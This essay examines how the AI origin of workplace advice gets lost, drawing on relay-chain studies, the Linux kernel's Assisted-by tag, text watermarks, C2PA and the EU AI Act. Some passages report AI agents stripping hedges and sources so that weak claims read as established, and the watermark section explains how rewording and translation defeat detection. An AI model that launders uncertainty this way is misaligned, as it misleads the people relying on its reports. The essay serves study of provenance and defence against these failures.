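Repetition does carry some information if the people repeating answers stop some of the wrong ones. Suppose a colleague catches half of the AI's mistakes and never rejects a correct answer. Out of 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, this colleague passes on all 70 correct ones and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so an answer that gets through is correct about 82% of the time (70 out of 85). In this example, one person who checks adds almost as much evidence as a second independent opinion, and people who only repeat the answer add none, however many there are. The manager could find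 out whether a colleague checked the answer or only repeated it by asking what they did to check it.

### A shared AI signal in a sequence of judgments

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, analysed double counting when everybody sees the same AI verdict. In their setting, users judge in turn whether an online news story is true, and each considers their own impression, an AI's credibility label and the judgments of earlier users. Economists use the term *information cascade* for when people in such a sequence follow what is already public regardless of their own impressions.

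If the first user thinks the AI is at least as accurate as their own impression, they follow the AI, and the next user learns nothing new from that judgment. The next user therefore does the same. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and each user's own impression is right 60% of the time. Ten users in a row will agree with the AI. An observer who took them for ten independent opinions, each 60% reliable, would put the odds that they are right at $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. The correct probability is still only 70%, the accuracy of the AI they all followed. Lu and colleagues prove that this overconfidence keeps growing with the number of users, while the evidence behind their agreement stays limited.

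If users trust their own impressions more than the AI, the first few judgments add evidence. This makes the group more likely to settle on the truth when the AI is wrong, but less likely when it is right. In the model, if users are right 70% of the time, the group settles on the truth in 89% of cases where the AI is right and 62% of cases where it is wrong. If they all defer to the AI, the figures are 100% and 0%.

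To see how people actually behave, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 participants each. The AI was right 75% of the time, while participants' own first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Fully rational participants who knew these accuracy rates would always have followed the AI. On average, participants who formed an impression before seeing the AI's verdict gave the verdict only about half as much weight as their own impression, but about 3.5 times as much as one earlier participant's judgment. Those who saw the verdict before forming an impression gave it about six times as much weight as one earlier participant's judgment.

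Participants varied widely around these averages. About 20% fell into a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough to start a cascade. About 46% trusted themselves well above the AI, and the rest were hard to classify.

So most people did not simply copy the AI, and their agreement with one another did not come only from its verdict. This is only partly reassuring, because their own impressions were nearly worthless and they would have been right more often if they had deferred to the AI. Coworkers might defer more than news readers do, though no experiment has measured this. Most people have some feeling about whether a headline is true, but someone who asks an agent about a database timeout may have no view of their own.

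Participants also knew that an AI verdict existed and that others had seen it, so a careful observer could have allowed for its influence. In the planning meeting, people who don't know about the agent cannot make that correction. Lu and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose where a crowd's judgments came from, to help people distinguish independent opinions from repeated responses to one AI.

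They also simulated giving each user a separate AI prediction. In a mixed group, where some users trusted the AI too much and others too little, this raised the share of correct outcomes from 85% to 99% when the AI was 85% accurate. They assumed that the predictions were independent. Two coworkers who ask the same agent the same question will often get the same mistake, and different models may share errors if they learned from similar text. The benefit to a real team would therefore probably be smaller.

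Another simulated remedy was to call in an expert whenever a group was slow to agree, because slow agreement can be a sign that people's own impressions conflict with a wrong answer from the AI. It worked poorly in the mixed group. With the more accurate AI, this rule called in the expert in only 13% of simulations, because users who deferred to the AI often made the group agree at once. For the same reason, an agent's answer may still need review even when a team accepts it quickly and unanimously.

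### Naming someone who can be questioned

Derek Rucker, a marketing professor, advises people who hear a rumour to ask "where it came from, whether the source was certain", according to the Kellogg School of Management. With AI advice, the best person to ask both questions is whoever consulted the agent, because they can look up the conversation. Asking the agent again may produce a new answer instead of an explanation of the old one.

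A useful attribution names both the agent and the person who asked it, as in "Priya got the thirty-second figure from the agent and hasn't tested it". A coworker who hears only "the agent says thirty seconds" doesn't know whom to question, and one who hears "Priya says thirty seconds" can't tell that the figure came from an agent.

Naming Priya also avoids the problem that makes people shorten chains. "A friend" means somebody different for each speaker, so an accurate description gets longer with every retelling. "Priya got it from the agent" stays true whoever says it, so speakers can leave out the people in between. It also takes no more words than the two-link attributions that participants in the rumour studies commonly used.

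Colleagues could still shorten it to "Priya says", especially if they respect Priya more than the agent. They would at least know whom to ask, and Priya could tell them about the agent if she still remembered using it.

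## What happens to attributions when AI agents relay text to each other

A colleague who missed the engineer's post about the timeout may get the advice from an AI agent that summarises the team's channel, perhaps working from another agent's summary. Each time the advice is summarised, "the agent suggests thirty seconds" can easily become "the timeout should be thirty seconds". In the rumour experiments, people left a credible source out of more than a third of their retellings. AI agents also lose quotes and hedges quickly when told to pass on what is important, but they keep much more when told to pass on everything or say how well supported a claim is.

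### A news article after 100 relays

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used *transmission chains*, in which each participant or model receives only the previous one's version of a text. Each chain consisted of 100 separate calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier calls. The instruction was always to share "the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A final call rewrote the text for a human reader. The researchers ran every chain 100 times because the model's output varies.

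The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Of the 26 details tracked, an average of 8.8 survived all 100 relays, and nearly all of the loss happened in the first 20. By the end, the text was about 50 words long, and rewriting it for a human restored almost nothing.

| Kind of detail | Share surviving 100 relays | Relays until half were gone |
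|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisation | 50% | More than 100 |
| Sums of money, quantities | Over 50% | More than 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Quotes, percentages, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Hedges, claims made by people in the article | Under 25% | 1 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara also say that relaying removes attributions, but they did not separately measure how often attributions survive. Names and quotes are only rough proxies for attributions, because a text can keep a person's name but drop what they said.

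One of the late versions shows how an attribution disappears. In the original, Councilman Robert Tran "argued that the timeline was unrealistic and the budget likely to increase", and mentioned a parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the relayed version, the renovation "faces significant risks, including a high probability of schedule delays" and overruns of up to 40%. This version omits Tran, so an opponent's argument reads like an established finding. It also applies the 40% figure to the libraries instead of the parks project, and gives a start date of January 2024, although the original gave no year. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the losses as deletion rather than replacement, but this version contains some of both.

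Another of their studies comes closer to testing attribution. The original text presented three views on access to personal data, using phrases such as "some observers suggest". After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. A second model rated the texts from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework), and the average rating rose from 1.33 to 3.29. One late version is a numbered list of "three primary trade-offs" that doesn't mention anyone who disagrees about them.

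### How certain the text sounds

Although hedges disappear this fast, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that relayed text comes to sound more certain only if it starts out cautious. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absurdly confident, and scored how assertive each was on a scale from 0 to 10. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended up near 4.4, with cautious texts gaining up to 1.78 points and confident ones losing up to 2.60.

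After many relays, an agent's guess about a timeout would therefore sound much like a firm recommendation, and the colleague could not tell from the wording which it had been. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem when an agent has to choose one option and the next agent sees only the choice, even if the first nearly chose something else. In their tests, passing on a signal of the first agent's uncertainty made the next agent less overconfident with every model they used.

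### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text to read either the originals or versions that had gone through the whole chain. Readers of the original library article answered an average of 3.24 out of four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for readers of the relayed version.

This happened because the text had lost information, not because readers forgot it. The relayed article no longer included how many jobs the project would create or who had called the timeline unrealistic, and only 2% and 1% of its readers answered those questions correctly. For the two facts it still contained, 78% and 88% answered correctly. These readers also seemed to sense that something was missing, rating whether they had enough information at 2.86 out of 7, compared with 3.49 for readers of the original.

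The finding that relayed text seems more credible comes from the sweetener texts, not the news article. On a 7-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a confident one. Trust rose by 0.74 points for the cautious text and 1.18 for the confident one. The researchers call these effects medium to large. They also say that readers found relayed text more polished, but they didn't ask readers about polish.

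However, almost any ordinary rewrite would have seemed more credible than the originals. One said it was "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called its conclusion "an irrefutable fact". The experiment therefore doesn't show that relaying a sensible message from an engineer would make it seem more credible.

The change to the source in the cautious text is more worrying. The original cited only "scattered observations", but the relayed version opens with "Recent research suggests", which makes a vague, weak source sound respectable. If the same thing happened to the timeout advice, "the agent suggests" might become "testing suggests". A colleague who asked where the number came from would then get a wrong answer, which is worse than getting none because they would stop looking.

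Relaying most affected how balanced a text seemed. Readers rated the text on data access about one point less fair after relaying (0.92 standard deviations). For a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, the rating fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7 (1.78 standard deviations).

### What two or three relays would lose

Few messages at work pass through 100 agents. But most of the loss comes early, so the start of the curve is the most relevant part. If a kind of detail disappears at a steady rate and half of it is gone after $h$ relays, the share left after $n$ relays is

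$$S(n) = 2^{-n/h}.$$

Hedges and claims had an $h$ of 1, so about 25% would remain after two relays and 13% after three. Quotes had an $h$ between 1 and 3, so at most 63% would remain after two relays and 50% after three. People's names had an $h$ of at least 7, so at least 82% would remain after two relays and 74% after three.

These estimates are rough, because the article contained only two quotes, two hedges and three claims, and a different article could give different rates. They still suggest that a claim can lose its qualifying words within a short chain. The figure of thirty seconds resembles the quantities that lasted, while "the agent suggests" is more like a hedge. The number would therefore probably be repeated after the mention of the agent had been dropped, though nobody has tested this with workplace advice.

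The instruction is a more serious objection, since a model told to pick out the important parts will leave things out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested agents that had to pass on everything. Each chain passed a work briefing through six relays. The briefing contained twelve facts, such as who owned a ticket and when it was due. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relaying model, at least 97.3% of the facts could still be recovered at the end in all five message formats. When the instruction also said to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, the figure was 100%.

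Relaying doesn't have to destroy details if the model is capable and its task is to preserve them. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82% of them, depending on the format. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced the ticket owner's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name remained at the end of 83% to 100% of them.

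Still, Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction is realistic, because developers often want agents to shorten what they pass on. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an agent that reads a customer's full order history and sends the main agent only the 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) it needs. This keeps the main agent focused, but a short attribution is easy to cut if nobody has listed it as something the main agent needs.

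Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model, but other models lose information too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that all six models it tested, from two providers, lost information when agents handed over what they had learned about a game's rules. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models repeatedly edited documents, and even the strongest, GPT 5.4, scored below 60% after 100 edits. The damage slowed but, unlike in the library chains, never levelled off. These two studies didn't measure attributions, so they support the general pattern of loss but not the particular rates for quotes and hedges.

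### Telling agents to keep the source

An agent may recognise that a source is weak and still fail to pass this on. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. In each set, several pages repeated a claim that came from a single weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 sets. They then had it write a briefing and answer a question using only that briefing. In 76 of 100 cases, the answer presented the claim as established. When they attached GPT-4o's verdict on the source to the briefing, the number fell to three.

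Asking for the same information in ordinary prose also worked. Jiao and colleagues required briefings to state what the claim was based on, and tested them with four OpenAI models. In 400 answers about weakly sourced claims, the models never described the claims as established. But they accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported claims, compared with all 384 when a correct verdict came as a fixed label. The prose briefings tended to include extra qualifications, which made the models too cautious.

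A label's reliability depends on the judgment behind it. Jiao and colleagues had a weaker model assign the labels. When it wrongly marked claims as well supported, the answering models called those claims established in 159 of 164 cases. If the first agent tells the others that someone has tested the thirty-second timeout, they will probably repeat that whether or not it's true.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attached a structured record to each claim, stating its source, whether evidence supported it and which agents had handled it. In their test, small open models passed along claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, relaying each one five times. When the claims were sent as plain text, 63% kept their meaning if one model did all the relaying, and 31% if five different models did. With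 the record, the figures were 97% and 96%.

This large improvement concerns the claim rather than its attribution, since the plain-text chains contained no source that could be lost. The record also gave the claim its own field, which may have made the models more likely to copy it than summarise it, whatever the other fields contained.

In the mixed chain, the fourth model returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time, so at most that share of records can have survived the whole chain intact. The fifth model managed 99.9%, but Cao and Dou checked each record only against the one that the model had received, so a model could pass by copying a damaged record. Software that stores the source separately and reattaches it after each relay would not depend on every model to copy it.

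Agents' memories can lose sources as well. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested mem0, a tool that condenses conversations into notes an agent can use later. The tool usually stored hedged statements as confident facts, such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Keeping the attribution didn't make agents treat the statement more cautiously.

That seems to conflict with the results from *LaunderBench*, but the labels there marked the evidence as weak. One of the attributions in the memory experiments was "a user states", which doesn't indicate whether the user is right.

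Sometimes the surrounding software, rather than the model, drops the attribution. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes software that merged an agent's notes and rebuilt the information attached to them from a fixed list of fields. It silently discarded everything else, including a tag another team relied on to see how each note had been generated. No instruction to the model would have prevented this. The developers added an automatic test to check that merging preserves the information later steps need.

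Another approach is to link each statement to the original. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a summarising system that stores the location of each source passage and removes any sentence whose link doesn't work. A reader of the relayed library article could then click on the "high probability of schedule delays" and trace it to Councilman Tran. A working link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, so somebody still has to read the passage. Other agents may also use links poorly. When Jiao and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini which pages cited which, it still called 22 of 30 weakly sourced claims established. It called none of them established once they told it what kind of source each claim had.

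For the timeout, the most useful link would lead to the engineer's conversation with the agent. But it is unclear how well any of these methods would preserve an origin from the first agent to the last. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, found that many systems record sources, but none of the benchmarks it reviewed tests the complete chain.

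## Tags, watermarks and disclosure rules that keep a record of AI use

A link back to the engineer's conversation with the agent is one kind of *provenance record*, which is information attached to a document or piece of code about how it was made and with what tools. Such a record doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but a person or program has to create it, and it has to stay with the advice as people pass it on. In 2026 the Linux kernel project required contributors to tag changes made with AI help. Only about one change in ten carried the tag, and the project dropped the requirement that autumn.

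### The Linux kernel's tag

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Developers around the world email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. In the version for Linux 7.0, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* required anyone who had used an AI tool to add a line like this one:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

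The line names the AI tool, the model version and any specialised programs that analysed the code. Contributors do not have to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

A different line, `Signed-off-by`, names the person responsible for the patch. Under the kernel's signing rules, which still apply, AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Whoever submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

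In April, Bommarito (2026) sent a patch that had both kinds of line. Two tags identified Claude and Codex, and the signature was his own. Anyone who later found a fault would know that AI had helped and whom to ask about it. "Priya got the thirty-second figure from the agent" gives the same information.

In July the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names were free advertising for software companies and gave developers little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked other developers for their views on the change, which appeared in a later version of the Linux kernel documentation. But nobody could use the shorter tag to find every change made with a particular model if that model turned out to repeat a dangerous mistake.

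Some developers thought it more useful to know what the AI had done. In a mailing-list reply, Pinchart (2026) quotes a suggestion to add a comment after the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

### How the tag is stored, and how it gets lost

The tag enters the project's history in four steps.

1. The contributor saves the change in Git, the program that keeps the project's history. Git stores it as a *commit*, which includes the changed code, the author's name and a message explaining the change. The tag is a line at the bottom of that message.
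2. The contributor emails the commit as a patch, and other developers review it on a public mailing list.
3. A maintainer applies the patch to their own copy of the kernel and adds a signature below the contributor's. The maintainer can still edit the message at this point.
4. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merges the maintainer's copy into the main kernel, including the commit messages.

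Git calculates each commit's identifier from its code, its message and the identifier of the commit before it. Deleting an AI-use tag from a commit's message would therefore change the identifiers of that commit and every later one, which other developers would notice. Removing a tag is easy before a patch is applied, and Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was doing this.

Tags can also disappear when developers combine several commits into one. Git's "squash" option lets the developer edit all the messages together, so the tag can survive, but it then also covers lines a person wrote without AI. The "fixup" option keeps only the earlier commit's message, so if AI helped with the later commit, that commit's code stays but its tag is lost. An ordinary merge avoids both problems because it keeps every commit.

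A developer can use Git to find the commit that last changed a line of code. If somebody has since reformatted the line, Git will show the reformatting commit, and the developer has to search further back to find the tag. Copying a whole commit into an older version of the kernel also copies its message, including the tag. But pasting a function into another project doesn't copy the tag, so the record is lost unless the person writes a new one.

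Suppose the team with the database timeout also keeps its settings in Git. If whoever changes the timeout tags the commit, an engineer investigating an outage a year later can find the tag. But that person heard the number in a meeting and used no AI tool, so they could follow the kernel's old rule and still leave no trace of the agent.

Under the old rules, as Pinchart quotes them, leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". In practice, the kernel's maintainers could do little about omissions. A participant in the July discussion of the tag pointed out that contributors can deny using AI, and that even many signs of AI use in a patch are not definite proof.

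### How often tags are missing

In April 2026, LWN (2026), a news site that covers kernel development, found the tag on 105 of more than 12,000 changes waiting to enter the kernel, or less than 1%. By October, 1,884 of 18,533 changes had the tag, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

To know how many tags were missing, one would have to know how many changes involved AI. If $a$ is the share of changes made with AI help and $t$ the share with a tag, and nobody adds a tag without having used AI, then

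$$\text{share of AI-assisted changes without a tag} = 1-\frac{t}{a},$$

$$\text{share of untagged changes that involved AI} = \frac{a-t}{1-t}.$$

The table gives the results for $t = 0.10$ and three possible values of $a$.

| Changes made with AI help | AI-assisted changes without a tag | Untagged changes that involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 22% |
| 50% | 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 89% | 89% |

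Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. They may not use them for every change, so the last row is probably too high. Even in the middle row, a maintainer who assumed an untagged patch was purely human work would be wrong almost half the time.

Disclosure rates are also low in other software projects. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) counted disclosures on pull requests, which are proposed changes on sites such as GitHub. The median rate in 2026 was 0.43% for eleven quantum computing projects and 4.56% for eight mainstream scientific ones. All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but three of the quantum projects do, so the difference may come partly from the rules. A few people can also distort these figures. In one project, half of all commits in 2026 carried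 a disclosure, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Students seem to leave out tags altogether. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits from three years of a prototyping course and found none of the co-author tags that coding agents can add. Where students acknowledged AI, they did so in ordinary sentences, which an automatic search for tags would miss.

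Whether a tag appears may depend more on the tool than on the person. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analysed 13,617 commits that mentioned AI tools and found that 31% explicitly credited AI with help. The 31% isn't a disclosure rate, because most of the other commits only mentioned a tool, as in "add Copilot support", and the sample left out people who didn't mention AI at all. The odds of explicit credit were 27 times higher for commits that mentioned Claude than for those that mentioned Copilot, so if 10% of the Copilot commits credited AI, about 75% of the Claude commits would. Much of this gap could come from what the tools write into commit messages by default. If so, changing a default would do more to keep the origin on record than asking people to remember a rule.

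Developers can, however, switch off or delete these default messages. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that, in a widely used research collection, 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human work contained explicit signs of an AI agent that the people who built the collection had missed. The paper also describes a change to a media player that added 8,770 lines without any agent's signature. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The available evidence couldn't show who was right.

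None of these studies distinguishes tags that contributors never wrote from tags that somebody later removed. Some projects require removal. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a review of AI policies, found that Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to delete AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". FreeCAD, a design program, asks for disclosure in the pull request and the commit message.

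### Why the kernel dropped the tag

In early July, the developer Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the tag because not everyone used it, it advertised AI companies, and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, disagreed with the first reason, replying, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). By October he also supported removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

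About 30 leading developers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on October 8. According to Linux Stans, some contributors had never read the rule, and others stayed quiet about using AI partly because they feared a backlash. Their fear resembles that of employees who expect to lose colleagues' trust. Torvalds thought many contributors were ashamed of using AI and worried that a compulsory tag might scare people away from the tools. He also thought contributors need to understand their code, whatever they used to write it.

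By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the tag. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but people at the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers will see the information there when they decide how closely to read the code, but Git doesn't store cover letters, so someone who investigates a bug years later will have to look for it in the mailing-list archive.

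LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. That's a real loss, though a tag on one change in ten was already a poor basis for judging that. The blog also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable in the US because AI output has no copyright there. This goes too far, since the official guidance it quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions.

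Linux kernel developers now rely more on checks that apply to every patch. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a system in which several AI models review each patch. The kernel's current rules also require an AI assistant that fixes a bug to state explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix.

### Watermarks in the wording

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a text's wording that a program can detect but readers can't see. It survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

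A language model writes one token at a time and scores every possible next token. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to sort all tokens at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small amount, $\delta$, to the score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green one by $e^{\delta}$. The model therefore uses more green tokens than people writing without the key, who use them about as often as chance predicts.

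To test a text, a program with the key sorts the tokens again and counts the green ones. If the text has $T$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, and the green list contains a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, the test score is

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose half of all tokens are green and the model uses green ones 65% of the time. In 400 tokens, it would use about 260 green tokens instead of the expected 200, which gives a $z$ of 6. About one human text in a billion would score that high. In a 25-token message about a timeout, the model would use about 16, which gives a $z$ of 1.4. Roughly one human message in nine would have at least that many green tokens.

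Technical facts are also difficult to watermark. With $\delta = 2$, the odds of a green token rise about sevenfold. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the model now picks a green one 88% of the time. But if "thirty" is red and had a 99.9% probability of being the next token, the model still writes it more than 99% of the time. The number in the advice therefore carries almost none of the watermark.

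Rewording replaces green tokens with tokens of either colour. If it reduced the green share of the 400-token text from 65% to 55%, $z$ would fall from 6 to 2, a score that about one human text in 44 would reach. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that a watermark could survive strong rewording by people, but that the detector then needed 800 tokens on average when set to wrongly flag only one human text in 100,000. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024), translating models' answers into another language reduced detection to the level of guessing.

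Even a watermark that nobody could remove would only record who chose the words, and the idea may have come from someone else. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people were worst at remembering the AI's part when it had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. Those sentences would have no watermark. Conversely, if an engineer tested a timeout and asked an AI to write up the result, the text would be watermarked even though the finding was the engineer's.

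### Signed files and writing logs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose standard attaches a signed record to a file. The program that makes or edits a picture, video or document lists what it did, such as generating an image with an AI model. It adds a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. If somebody has changed the file without signing a new record, the hashes won't match.

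The signature proves who made the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true or complete. People can also remove the record, so a missing record doesn't show that a person made the file. The standard allows for a watermark that leads back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere, which helps with pictures. It is less useful for workplace advice, because a colleague who copies two lines from a signed report into a chat normally doesn't bring the record along.

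Both methods show little about how a person and an AI worked together. To record this, Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues built HaLLMark, a text editor with a built-in language model, which they describe in *The HaLLMark Effect* (2024). The editor stores the writer's prompts and the model's answers, and shows which passages the AI wrote or influenced. The researchers tried it with 13 creative writers and found that it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership. They didn't study whether readers would look at such a record or act on it.

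A log of this kind is most useful when people forget where advice came from, because it is made before anyone forgets and people can use it to correct a confident but mistaken memory. But if the engineer asks an agent in another window and types its answer, "thirty seconds," into the editor, the editor will record the words as the engineer's own.

The table compares what happens to each record when people pass advice on.

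| Record | Copying the text | Rewording it | Repeating it aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in a commit message | Lost, unless the message is copied too | Stays with the old version | Lost |
| Statistical watermark | Survives, but is hard to detect in a short passage | Weakens or disappears | Survives only if someone transcribes a long passage word for word |
| C2PA record | Usually lost when someone copies text out of the file | No longer matches the text | Lost |
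| Writing log | Stays in the tool, where the writer can look it up | Continues if the writer rewords it in the tool | Lost |
| A sentence naming the agent | Survives if copied with the advice | Survives if the writer keeps it | Survives if the speaker repeats it |

Only the disclosure sentence has a realistic chance of reaching someone who hears the advice in a meeting, but it is also the easiest record to leave out, as the rumour experiments and the nutrition messages showed. A team could therefore use a sentence for people about to act on the advice and a log for anyone who needs to check it later.

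### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out disclosure duties. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and offer it or put it into use under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one in their work.

Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video, and make sure software can detect that this content is artificial. The mark must be as robust as technically feasible. The marking duty doesn't cover systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input.

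The Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written article and takes responsibility for it doesn't have to tell readers about the AI. This exception resembles the kernel's rule on signatures in that someone is accountable for the text.

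These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, a week after an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. The amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It left Article 50 largely unchanged but gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. Newer systems had to do so from their first day, according to compliancehub.wiki. The duties to disclose chatbots, deepfakes and published text have applied since August.

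The duty to disclose AI text doesn't cover most messages between coworkers. An engineer who pastes an agent's answer into a team channel isn't publishing it to inform the public, and a database timeout is rarely a matter of public interest. A company announcement about a data breach could be covered, but only once published.

The provider's duties apply in the workplace only to a limited extent. The agent's answer should carry a machine-readable mark when the engineer receives it, but Article 50 doesn't require the engineer to preserve the mark or colleagues to look for it. The provider must also ensure the engineer can tell that the agent is an AI, which the engineer already knows. A company that puts its own agent on an internal forum may count as a provider and have to make clear to employees who interact with it there that it is an AI. People who hear the advice from a colleague are the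 most likely to be unaware of its origin, but the disclosure rule doesn't cover them because they aren't interacting with the agent.

### The costs of keeping records

Labels become less informative as AI use becomes normal. If nine patches in ten involve AI and all nine carry a tag, a reviewer learns little from the tag. The kernel developer Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. One participant in the July discussion already considered the existing tag "just noise". Readers can also stop noticing labels. In the nutrition experiment, most people missed or forgot a note below a single short text.

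More detailed labels would help with this but take more work. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project that makes contributors choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". The last category includes work done without AI, so the scheme doesn't separate a little help from none. A team could also keep machine-readable marks on everything and show a visible label only when somebody is about to change an important setting. Readers would then see fewer labels, and would see them when the origin matters.

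Automatic logs avoid the extra work but record far more than where advice came from. An engineer's prompts show what they didn't know, how long they were stuck and which ideas they abandoned. Managers could use them to judge performance, and the experiments on disclosure give employees good reason to fear this. Usage data can easily become a target, as it did at the medical-device company that set a monthly quota for queries to its AI assistant. Employees who feel watched may use a private phone for the questions they want to hide, and the company's log would then miss them.

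An employer could reduce this risk by letting employees keep their own logs and share only the conversation behind a recommendation. It could also promise not to use logs in performance reviews, but this would help only if employees believed it. Deleting logs after a month would protect employees better, but a bad timeout setting may not cause an outage until long after the log is gone. Before the log is deleted, the engineer could add one line to the settings file's history giving the date, the agent, who asked it and whether anyone had tested the answer.
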